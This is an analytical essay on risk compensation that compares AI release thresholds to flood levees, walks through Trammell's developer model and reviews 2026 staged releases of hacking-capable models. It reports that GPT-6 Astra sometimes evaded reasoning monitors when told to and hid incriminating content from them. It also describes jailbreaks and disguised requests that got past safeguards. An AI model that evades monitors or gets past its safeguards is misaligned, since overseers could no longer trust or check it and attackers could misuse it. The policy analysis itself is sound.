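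The levee effect explains why so much property was in the flood's path, but not why the walls broke. According to Brookings' *Twenty Years after Hurricane Katrina and the failures of the federal levees*, the system was supposed to withstand a once-in-250-years storm. Local and federal authorities had also quarreled over its design, which greatly delayed its completion. Sounder walls might have prevented much of the damage, even with the new suburbs behind them.

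### When building behind a wall is worth the risk

The new houses can be worth building even though they increase the worst possible loss. In the invented town, the extra $200 million of property adds $1.2 million to the average annual loss. The people who move there come out ahead if living near the river is worth more than that to them each year and a severe flood wouldn't ruin them. White's group accepted in 1958 that new building might be warranted if the occupants understood the risk and did not increase the danger to anyone else.

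The calculation changes when someone else pays for the wall. Dunham explained this with plots of land that differ only in how often they flood. Suppose a plot would be worth $100,000 if it never flooded. If floods are likely to cost the owner $30,000 over time, the plot is worth $70,000. He will still use it, and would pay up to $30,000 for a wall. If floods would cost him $100,000 or more, the plot is worth nothing and he leaves it empty. A free public wall makes either plot worth $100,000. But if protecting the empty plot costs taxpayers $150,000, the owner gains $100,000 and the country as a whole loses $50,000.

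Nicholas Pinter, who led the Sny Island study, thinks a levee is appropriate when the people and buildings it protects are concentrated, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento meets his criteria, but Natomas does not, because it was a largely undeveloped flood plain when the levee was built and billions of dollars of building followed. He says developers and the local tax base benefited from that levee, while residents and taxpayers were left with the remaining risk.

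House prices suggest that many recent American levees were poor value. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, studied levees that the Corps has built since 1990. Homes behind them gained 2.8% in value, or $862 million, while nearby homes without protection lost up to 1.1%, or $631 million, because of greater flood risk. These losses canceled nearly three-quarters of the gain. Where Bradt and Aldy could find construction costs, most projects cost more than they were worth. However, their figures leave out the wider regional economy and would undervalue a levee that mainly protects farms, like the one at Sny Island.

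### Why a release threshold resembles a levee

Building behind a levee is slow, legal and approved by officials, whereas a belted driver who speeds up decides alone, in seconds, and often breaks the law. American flood hazard maps leave out land behind federally accredited levees, although those levees can still fail. A company that raises its release threshold also formally decides that what used to be too dangerous is now acceptable, and it can add a great deal of exposure at once. New Orleans is a warning against counting such exposure as a benefit. If a company pays for hospital updates in order to release a stronger model, as in the earlier example, it plans from the start to use up some of the added safety.

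A driver who wears a seat belt controls both the protection and the driving, but responsibility for a levee is divided. The Corps builds the levee and usually hands it to a local body, which must pay for all the upkeep, while state and local governments decide what people may build behind it. Responsibility is divided even further when an AI company raises its release threshold, because the company has no say in how hospitals and software companies maintain the defenses it relies on.

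People who add to the exposure may also expect others to provide the protection afterward. Ouazad and Kahn quote an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in which it would be best if nobody built on a certain flood plain, but any houses already there would be worth protecting. Builders know this, so they build, and the government then has to put up levees. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that couldn't commit in advance built a much larger levee system, and three to four times as many people moved onto the flood plain. An AI company might similarly release a powerful hacking model before hospitals are ready, expecting the government to pay for their security once the danger is real.

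The added exposure is also hard to undo. Scientific American points out that New Orleans can't now remove sections of its levees to let the river rebuild the wetlands, because floods would ruin the homes and industry behind them. In one of Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a levee that lasted only ten years affected where people lived for more than fifty years. A company can lower its threshold again, but by then customers may depend on the model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

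### Rivers and attackers

In the invented town, the chance of a severe flood stayed at 1% a year however many houses people built. Attackers, by contrast, look for valuable targets and weak defenses, and when they fail they can try another way in. If the town's growth had raised the yearly chance of a severe loss from 1% to just 1.5%, the average yearly loss with three times the property would have been $2.7 million, more than before the wall.

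Raising a release threshold also differs from building houses behind a flood wall because a flood can damage new houses, but they put no extra pressure on the wall. A stronger AI model is a tool that people can use to do damage, so in that respect raising the threshold is more like letting more water into the river.

Engineers can estimate how often a river will reach a given height because some gauge records go back to the end of the 19th century. Climate change makes those records a less reliable guide, but they are still much better than the sparse data AI developers have on past attacks.

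Some of the differences favor AI developers. Police can arrest attackers, and a software company can send a fix to thousands of hospitals in days, while a city may wait decades for a levee. Attackers also often have to break into hospitals one at a time, whereas a flood reaches every house on low ground. But if the hospitals rely on the same software, a single flaw can expose all of them, and the worst possible loss grows with each hospital that installs the software.

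## A model of a developer that trades safety for capability

Drivers, patients and people on flood plains gave up very different shares of their protection, so their behavior is a poor guide to what an AI developer would do. A simple model can at least show what the answer depends on. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) describes a developer that decides how capable an AI system to release after others have worked to make AI safer. If the developer is free to choose, better protection may lead it to take so much extra risk that a catastrophe becomes more likely. A release threshold can prevent this, depending on how far it rises. Trammell says he doesn't know whether the effect is large or small for AI. His model and related models by other researchers are theoretical, and none measures the size of the effect.

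### The developer's choice

Trammell's model has two main quantities. C is how capable the released AI is, or how widely people use it. S is how much others have done to make it safe, which can include societal defenses such as patched hospital software. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. If C is 0, there is no danger and P is 1. As C rises, P falls, but more slowly when S is large. Doubling both C and S leaves P unchanged.

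If all goes well, the developer's payoff is C + k. If there is a catastrophe, it is zero. The developer therefore chooses C to maximize

expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A capability of 0 represents the most capable AI that carries no risk of catastrophe, so k is the developer's payoff if it releases nothing riskier. Since a catastrophe has a payoff of zero, k also measures how much the developer prefers this outcome to a catastrophe. If k = 0, the developer considers the two equally bad, perhaps because its owners expect to be ruined either way. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical, because most people would rather live without advanced AI than die from it.

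A small increase in C raises the payoff from success by a proportion of 1/(C + k) for each unit added. It also lowers the chance of success by a proportion of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability as long as it gains more than it loses, and stops when the two are equal:

1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

(If S is smaller than k, the developer releases nothing risky and C is 0.) Putting this choice into the first formula gives P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

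When k is 0, C always equals S. If safety doubles, the developer doubles capability, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 0.37. The added capability fully offsets the added safety, as happened with the driver in the LibreTexts model, whose payoff had the same form.

When k is positive, the increase in capability more than offsets the gain in safety. The developer sets C + k equal to S, so when S doubles, C + k must double too. Because k is fixed, C must more than double. Capability therefore grows proportionally faster than safety, and P falls.

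When k = 1, the developer chooses C = 1 at S = 2, and P is 0.61. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3, and P falls to 0.47. Safety has doubled, but the chance of catastrophe has risen from 39% to 53%. The developer has still chosen well by its own standards, because its expected payoff has risen from 1.21 to 1.89.

Extra safety helps only when k is negative, meaning that the developer would rather have a catastrophe than go without advanced AI. At k = −1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises P from 0.22 to 0.29. This developer takes more risk than the others at every level of safety, but because it already takes so much, it adds proportionally less when safety improves.

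### Adding a release threshold

Now suppose a threshold prevents the developer from releasing anything with a capability above 1. At S = 2 this makes no difference, because the developer with k = 1 chooses C = 1 anyway. At S = 4 the developer would choose C = 3, but the threshold limits it to C = 1, so P rises to 0.78 instead of falling to 0.47.

The result depends on how far the threshold then rises. The expected fall in catastrophe risk is from 39% to 22%, and the offset in this table is the share of that fall that the extra capability cancels.

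| | Safety (S) | Capability (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe (P) | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before defenses improve | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | |
| Threshold stays at 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Threshold rises to 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 53% |
| Threshold rises to 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 100% |
| No threshold | 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 178% |

P depends only on the ratio of C to S, so raising the threshold in proportion to safety leaves the risk unchanged. The hospital developer did this when it doubled its threshold after the software updates. A developer that keeps risk at a fixed limit therefore cancels the whole benefit of better defenses, and the public is safer only if the threshold rises proportionally less than defenses have improved.

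The developer has a reason to push for a higher threshold. If the threshold stays at 1, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.56 because a catastrophe is less likely. Raising the threshold to 2 would increase the payoff to 1.82, and removing the threshold would increase it to 1.89. Most of the developer's gain from a higher threshold therefore comes from raising it from 1 to 2, which would also use up the public's entire gain in safety.

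A related choice arises in proposals to slow AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe with rules that fix how a company divides its computing power. The ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary, while fixed shares of computing power set the dates and let the risk vary. A fixed capability threshold is more like the fixed shares, because the public is safer if protection turns out better than expected and less safe if it turns out worse.

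The value of S is unknown, however. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and the effect of defenses on the worst attacks is similarly uncertain. Suppose people believe that S has risen from 2 to 4 when it has reached only 3. A threshold of 2 then gives a P of 0.51, worse than before defenses improved, while a threshold of 1.5 gives 0.61, the same as before. Raising the threshold only partway leaves some margin in case people overestimate the defenses.

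### An upper limit on useful capability

The developer in Trammell's model can always gain by adding capability. In real life, taking more risk eventually stops bringing any benefit, even to someone who doesn't care about danger. For example, an airline could fly faster and skip the safety video, but passengers would save only a few minutes and a little money.

Aviation also shows how the effect of safety improvements can change direction. Trammell notes that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early improvements made flying popular, which created more opportunities to crash. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the danger of each flight, because there was little to gain from flying more recklessly.

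We can add such a limit to the model by assuming that capability beyond 3 is useless or impossible to build. With k = 1, the developer reaches the limit at S = 4, where P is 0.47. Further safety improvements no longer lead to more capability, so P rises, returning to 0.61 at S = 6 and reaching 0.78 at S = 12. Safety has to triple from its starting level of 2 to bring the risk back to where it began, and the public is better off only if safety improves beyond that.

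Trammell finds the sudden stop at the limit implausible. He expects that making planes 1% safer would still make pilots a little more careless or lead people to fly a little more. But he thinks the distance from the limit explains why compensation is greater in stock-car racing than in ordinary driving.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the limit is the best model a company can currently build. This limit rises as AI improves, unlike the limit on what airline passengers gain from a reckless pilot.

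It also matters which models a defense works against. In the formula, S protects against AI at every level of capability, so adding capability becomes less risky as S rises. Trammell recommends work that makes moderately capable systems safer but does less for the most capable ones. Suppose an update raises S from 2 to 4 against models with a capability of up to 1, but leaves it at 2 against stronger ones. With k = 1, the developer's expected payoff is 1.56 if it stays at a capability of 1, and at most 1.21 if it goes beyond. It therefore stays at 1 voluntarily, and P rises to 0.78 without any threshold. A defense that strong models can defeat is a bad reason to raise a threshold, but it also gives developers less incentive to raise one.

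### Misjudged safety and slow responses

A developer chooses C based on the safety it perceives, so one that always believes S is twice its true value takes far too much risk. This error alone doesn't change whether extra safety helps. With k = 1, the developer chooses C = 3 when S is really 2, and P is 0.22. When S is really 4, it chooses C = 7 and P falls to 0.17, so safety work backfires much as it does for a developer that judges S correctly.

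Misjudging the improvement itself can make a bigger difference. Suppose the developer knows that S starts at 2, and S then rises to 4. If the developer notices only half the increase and thinks S is 3, it chooses C = 2 and the risk doesn't change. If it notices nothing, C stays at 1 and P rises to 0.78. But if S has risen only to 3 and the developer believes it is 4, it chooses C = 3 and P drops to 0.37. Exaggerated claims about a defense can therefore do enough harm to outweigh its benefit.

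This gives a reason to prefer protections that seem less effective than they are, although Trammell notes that a safety technique helps little if the developer doesn't know about it and use it. Societal defenses don't have this limitation, since a hospital's software updates work even if no AI company has heard of them. But a developer that raises its threshold when defenses improve will be looking for news of such updates.

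Developers also take time to respond. Until they do, an improvement in safety reduces risk by the full expected amount. Suppose P is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in a year, and the developer with k = 1 takes two years to respond when S rises from 2 to 4. After two years, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe is 61%, compared with 37% if safety had never improved. The developer then moves to C = 3, and by the end of the fourth year the chance is 14% in both cases. After that, the chance is lower with the safety improvement than without it. The delay helps most if people use it to build further defenses, or if the danger is temporary.

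Delay also makes compensation hard to detect. A researcher who sees no riskier releases a month after publishing a safety technique can't conclude that there will be none. The same is true of a developer that finds no extra attacks a month after raising its threshold.

### How much developers hold back

One commenter on Trammell's post objected that developers were not holding back much because of safety and perhaps never would. If a company would release the same model however dangerous it was, better protection would reduce risk without making the company less cautious. Trammell largely agreed about developers at the time, but he thought this had a good chance of changing once AI could offer enormous benefits while posing large dangers.

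That exchange took place in 2024, and it describes the companies of 2026 less well. OpenAI has limited access to Astra's cyber abilities, so there is now some restraint that a company could relax as defenses improve. More companies also say they want restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support. But companies can support a slowdown without slowing down, so compensation is a more realistic concern for a model that a company has finished and withheld than for AI development as a whole.

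The same commenter pointed out that developers may disagree about the danger. If everyone is holding back, the developer with the lowest estimate of the risk is likely to go ahead first. Much safety work, including tests of dangerous capabilities, helps people agree on the size of the risk. This could stop the most optimistic developer from going ahead, even if it also reassures some of the others. Trammell accepts that such tests differ from work that raises S, since they can show that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought.

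The model also assumes that the developer suffers in a catastrophe. This is reasonable for a disaster that kills everyone, Trammell's main example, but less so for a break-in to a hospital's computers, where patients bear most of the harm. A company that lost nothing from such attacks would already release the most capable AI it could, so software updates would reduce risk by their full amount, but from a much higher starting level. Legal liability, regulation and concern for its reputation may make a company more careful, but they also create restraint that it can later relax.

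Finally, the size of the developer's response depends on the formula for P, though the general lesson that safety can make added capability less risky doesn't depend on any one formula. Another commenter objected that the chance of catastrophe should barely rise at first, because some useful AI is harmless. Trammell replied with P = 1 − C²/S, under which risk rises slowly at first. At k = 0, the developer still offsets all of the safety gains, and P stays at two-thirds whatever S is. He also suggests that P = S/(C + S) gives the same results, but its result is more extreme. Once S exceeds k, the developer gains from every increase in capability and never stops adding more.

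Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, since safety efforts usually seem to work when researchers measure their effects. His model is better evidence that a rational developer could take on enough extra risk to outweigh a safety improvement than that this is likely.

### Competing developers

A developer with rivals has a further reason to trade added safety for capability. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of companies competing to build a risky technology. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that after a safety breakthrough, each company could keep the same performance with less risk, but it can also accept more risk to outperform its rivals, which can cancel the entire benefit. Small breakthroughs may achieve nothing. Total safety rises only when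 safety becomes so cheap that companies reach the point where better performance is too expensive to pursue.

Modeling Cooperation considers a more than full offset highly unlikely in practice. In the competition model, it occurs only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Trammell gets the same result without competition, but S in his formula also protects at every level of capability. Whether real defenses do this is therefore crucial to applying either model. The hospital updates halved one AI model's success rate but reduced a better model's rate by only a fifth, so they would not meet this condition.

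*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how competing developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. In the model, safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. If it becomes harder quickly enough, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely, even though developers can afford more safety work. In one version, doubling the computing power spent on both performance and safety lowers the odds of a safe outcome by 16% when safety is highly sensitive to performance, and raises them by 19% when it is much less sensitive. Subsidies in the model can also reduce safety. A very large subsidy to a careful developer lets it outpace its rivals and concentrate on safety, but subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than the others often makes everyone less safe.

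One company's threshold may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing toward AI that outperforms top human experts. The race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes from a scenario rather than an estimate. The chance would be 4% if all three followed the pace that was best for them jointly. If one company slows to that pace alone, the others slow only part of the way. Making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, reduces the chance only to 54%. In this model, too, extra safety is worth much more when capability growth is also limited.

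Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and the participants had much less to lose than an AI company does.

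Faster progress on safety doesn't always lead competing companies to take more risk. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while the safe level of capability rises steadily, for example because institutions become better prepared. Capability is dangerous only above this level. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by letting capability rise only as fast as the safe level.

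Suppose the danger above the safe level is constant. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and the safe level rises at a fraction g of the top development speed. Companies that start with equal capability can sustain restraint only if the danger is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger is greater than (1 − g)α, constant racing no longer makes sense. With α = 2 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5, so a danger of 0.3 leads to a race. When g is 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the companies pace themselves at the same danger. Pacing then slows each company by only a tenth, so each gains less by racing.

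The companies in this model follow a release threshold that rises with defenses, and they avoid catastrophe by doing so. But they can see exactly where the safe level is, and staying at or below it carries no risk. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for longer, because one company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

### Safety that postpones failure

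In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a related argument in which nobody chooses to take more risk. They imagine a rock climber who is 4 feet up and certain to fall. She asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so with it she risks death instead of a few broken bones.

They apply the same reasoning to AI. If a serious failure is certain, and will be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens, then safety measures that postpone it until AI is more powerful do more harm than good. Their example of such a failure is an event that kills at least 10,000 people.

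Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and requires a precision that destruction does not. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, one lapse at a high level of power could be disastrous. Another reply is to rely on limiting the damage after a failure. They accept that this is often worthwhile, and that handles on the rock face could help the climber both avoid a fall and slow one. But they think such measures face the same obstacles as prevention and may encourage faster development.

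The third reply is that later failures count too. Suppose AI gains one unit of power each year, and a failure does damage equal to its power at the time. If the chance of failure is 50% a year, the first failure comes in year 2 on average. Safety measures that cut the chance to 25% postpone it to year 4, when it does twice as much damage. But if AI keeps gaining power after each failure, the expected damage over ten years falls from 27.5 to 13.75, because failures are half as common. The argument that delay makes failure worse is much stronger if an early failure would stop or slow AI's growth, for example by shocking governments into action. Cappelen and colleagues reply that learning from failures is slow and that repeating a bad policy makes it worse, but neither point shows that an early disaster would stop development.

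Readers of a forum post with the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues raised other objections. One asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That is partly fair, since the argument relies mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Another noted that developers seem to rush ahead even without promising safety methods, in which case withholding those methods won't stop them from building more capable systems. A third complained that the argument ignores pausing, which many people worried about AI consider the most important safety measure.

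*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that safety research requires the ability to stop or limit development, because knowing a system is unsafe is of little use to people who can't prevent its release. A release threshold is one such limit. If the climber has to come down at 10 feet with or without chalk, the chalk can't lead to a fall from 50 feet, unless seeing her climb more steadily persuades someone to raise the limit.

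### When a weak safety rule backfires

Outside protection can also lead a developer to do less safety work of its own. Economists call this crowding out. Trammell omits it from his main model to focus on capability. Crowding out matters for release thresholds because a company that trusts hospitals to defend themselves might weaken its filter instead of releasing a stronger model.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes how a safety rule can have this effect. One company builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Both can pay to make it safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. In the simplest version, with equal costs and no rules, they bring safety to 0.50.

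Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The first company can then spend nothing on safety, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference. If they share revenue equally, the first company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, and safety drops to 0.49. The loss of safety is tiny in this example. A rule that requires 0.50 or more can't backfire in this way, and requiring 0.5 from the first company and 1 from the specialist doubles safety and leaves both with higher profits than without rules.

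Hospitals could end up in the specialist's position if a government made them meet a modest security standard and AI companies relaxed their own safeguards in response. However, the specialist in the model can walk away from the deal, which limits how much work the first company can shift onto it. A hospital can't opt out of being a target, and it gets no share of the AI company's revenue. The government would therefore also need to require AI companies to keep their safeguards.

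More encouragingly, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition generally leads companies selling products built on someone else's model to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. But the paper analyzes accidents with the products themselves, which can drive customers away, whereas a hospital that criminals attack may not be a customer of any AI company.

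## Cyber defenses and the staged releases of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each developed a model so good at hacking that the company delayed or restricted its release, but each offered a version to the public within months. Both companies were helping outside organizations fix their software in the meantime. If they went ahead because defenses had improved, these releases would show how a threshold that rises with defenses works in practice.

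### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its strong security.

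Anthropic instead gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. The project began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organizations, some in power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

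Anthropic's stated condition for wider release was better model safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less capable model. The condition did not depend on how much its partners had repaired, so the public could get an equally capable model while most of the flaws were still open, or still be without one long after the partners had fixed them all.

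### How much Mythos Preview added

To use a software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on both skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

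Some people had thought the two models were about equally good. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to older benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also reported that the model improved on earlier ones, significantly so in simulated attacks that require many steps.

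The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

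So Mythos Preview's clearest gain was in a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. A software company can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, although a working exploit helps prove that the flaw is real. The spending also makes the number of flaws found a poor measure of how much safer software has become, since either a better model or a longer search could produce the same increase.

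### The release of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on June 2, it wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards were "now robust enough". Anthropic may have completed its final tests during that week, but the world's software can't have become much safer in that time.

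Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing's partners got Mythos 5, which has no such restriction on cybersecurity. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Fable 5 as blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

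Anthropic did what the developer in the hospital example did when it added a filter and repeated the test. Anthropic released a more capable model but tried not to increase the hacking ability available to the public. It wrote that models of this class had reached "a threshold where they present significant risks", but it did not claim that this threshold had moved.

The release therefore depended on how hard the filter was to get around. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model act as if it had no safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, although the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they used one on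 a large scale. To help catch them, it began keeping records of customers' use for 30 days.

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said the technique revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

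Anthropic argued that its safeguards had made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This marginal-risk standard can loosen whether or not hospitals have fixed any of their security vulnerabilities.

The government lifted the order after 18 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Anthropic had added a filter against one technique reported by Amazon researchers, and a government testing center had reviewed the filter. Anthropic also restored Mythos 5 to some American organizations, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5*. Again, a change to the model's safeguards allowed wider access. The episode also shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own service.

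### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI had a written threshold for the decision it faced in August. Under its Preparedness Framework, as the company explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them.
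- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a complete attack of a new kind on well-protected targets.

The definition refers to well-protected real-world systems, so better defenses could raise the threshold without any change in the wording. If the makers of browsers and operating systems fixed most of the flaws in their software, a model that had met the first condition might no longer meet it. But the threshold would rise with the best defenses, not the average ones. A model that could no longer break into a well-protected browser might still break into the systems of a small hospital that hasn't updated its software for two years.

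How OpenAI tests a model also matters. Of three tests given to Astra, the model that later became GPT-6 Astra, only the last would automatically become harder as defenses improved. The first was a benchmark of known flaws, on which Astra got a perfect score. That score would stay the same however much software improved. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. In the third test, experts set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and developed working exploits.

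### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

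Some of the delay was due to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, rather than to weak defenses at hospitals or power companies. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later because it believed its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI kept the threshold unchanged and added safeguards, as its framework allows. It initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with other approved defenders to follow.

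One of OpenAI's tests measured how often its models refused harmful cybersecurity requests disguised to get past their safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If attackers made the same requests equally often, each successful request to Astra would have to do about 4.8 times as much harm as one to Sol to cancel the improvement. That is a large margin, but Astra is much better at hacking, and attackers will invent disguises that aren't in the test. The test also leaves out OpenAI's other layers of protection.

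One of those layers, OpenAI's monitoring of what its models write while they reason toward an answer, became less reliable. *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules, so the overall risk may still have fallen. But the more capable model was harder to monitor, much as the updates in the hospital example worked less well against a better model.

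Defenders had a longer head start with Mythos Preview than with Astra. Glasswing gave its partners nine weeks before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. OpenAI spent the 27 days between its first warning and Astra's release mainly on its own safeguards, and many defenders didn't get Astra's strongest abilities until after the launch. In the meantime, they had less capable tools. On August 10, OpenAI announced a new cybersecurity model and two new levels of access for approved defenders in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

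Neither company cited a measured improvement in outside defenses as a reason for release. Competition is harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic wrote that its priority had been to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards also blocked many harmless requests, and it expected rivals to catch up soon. But a company that wanted to give its customers a better product might have written the same thing.

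OpenAI continued to restrict its strongest tools in the autumn, and in November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concerns about misuse. Both companies had so far widened access to the most dangerous abilities by approving more users rather than by raising the threshold for public release.

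### The defender's window

In October 2026, OpenAI argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* for acting quickly, mainly because it saw the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had made the case at more length in *The Defender's Window*.

The argument starts from the fact that a few companies have the best models and can reserve the hacking abilities for defenders they trust. Brockman wrote that open-weight models with such abilities were only a few months behind. Until those models catch up and attackers can download similar tools, defenders can search for vulnerabilities with better tools than most attackers have.

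Defenders have a second advantage, according to OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, because they can give an AI direct access to their own code. Brockman also hopes for more lasting gains. OpenAI is training its models to write more secure software, and he expects AI to produce mathematical proofs that programs are secure, which people have found too laborious to write for most software. If this works, defenders could stay ahead even after attackers get the same models.

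There is less evidence for the window than for the danger. OpenAI's chart shows defenses improving slowly, then quickly, until they match the best models, but OpenAI labels the curves as illustrations, not measurements or forecasts. OpenAI also sells some of the tools it urges defenders to use, so independent figures would be especially helpful.

Even if the window is real, it closes when other developers catch up, which may happen before defenders finish their repairs. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in six months. A software company finds a flaw after two months and needs two weeks to repair it. A large hospital installs the update a month later, with two and a half months to spare. A small hospital takes five months to install it, so attackers have six weeks to use the flaw against it.

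The argument therefore gives companies a good reason to help defenders first, but not to raise a threshold on a fixed date. Restrictions may achieve less once the window closes, but the small hospital would still be exposed.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On May 22, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. It wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and repair flaws, rather than on how quickly they could find them, as it once had.

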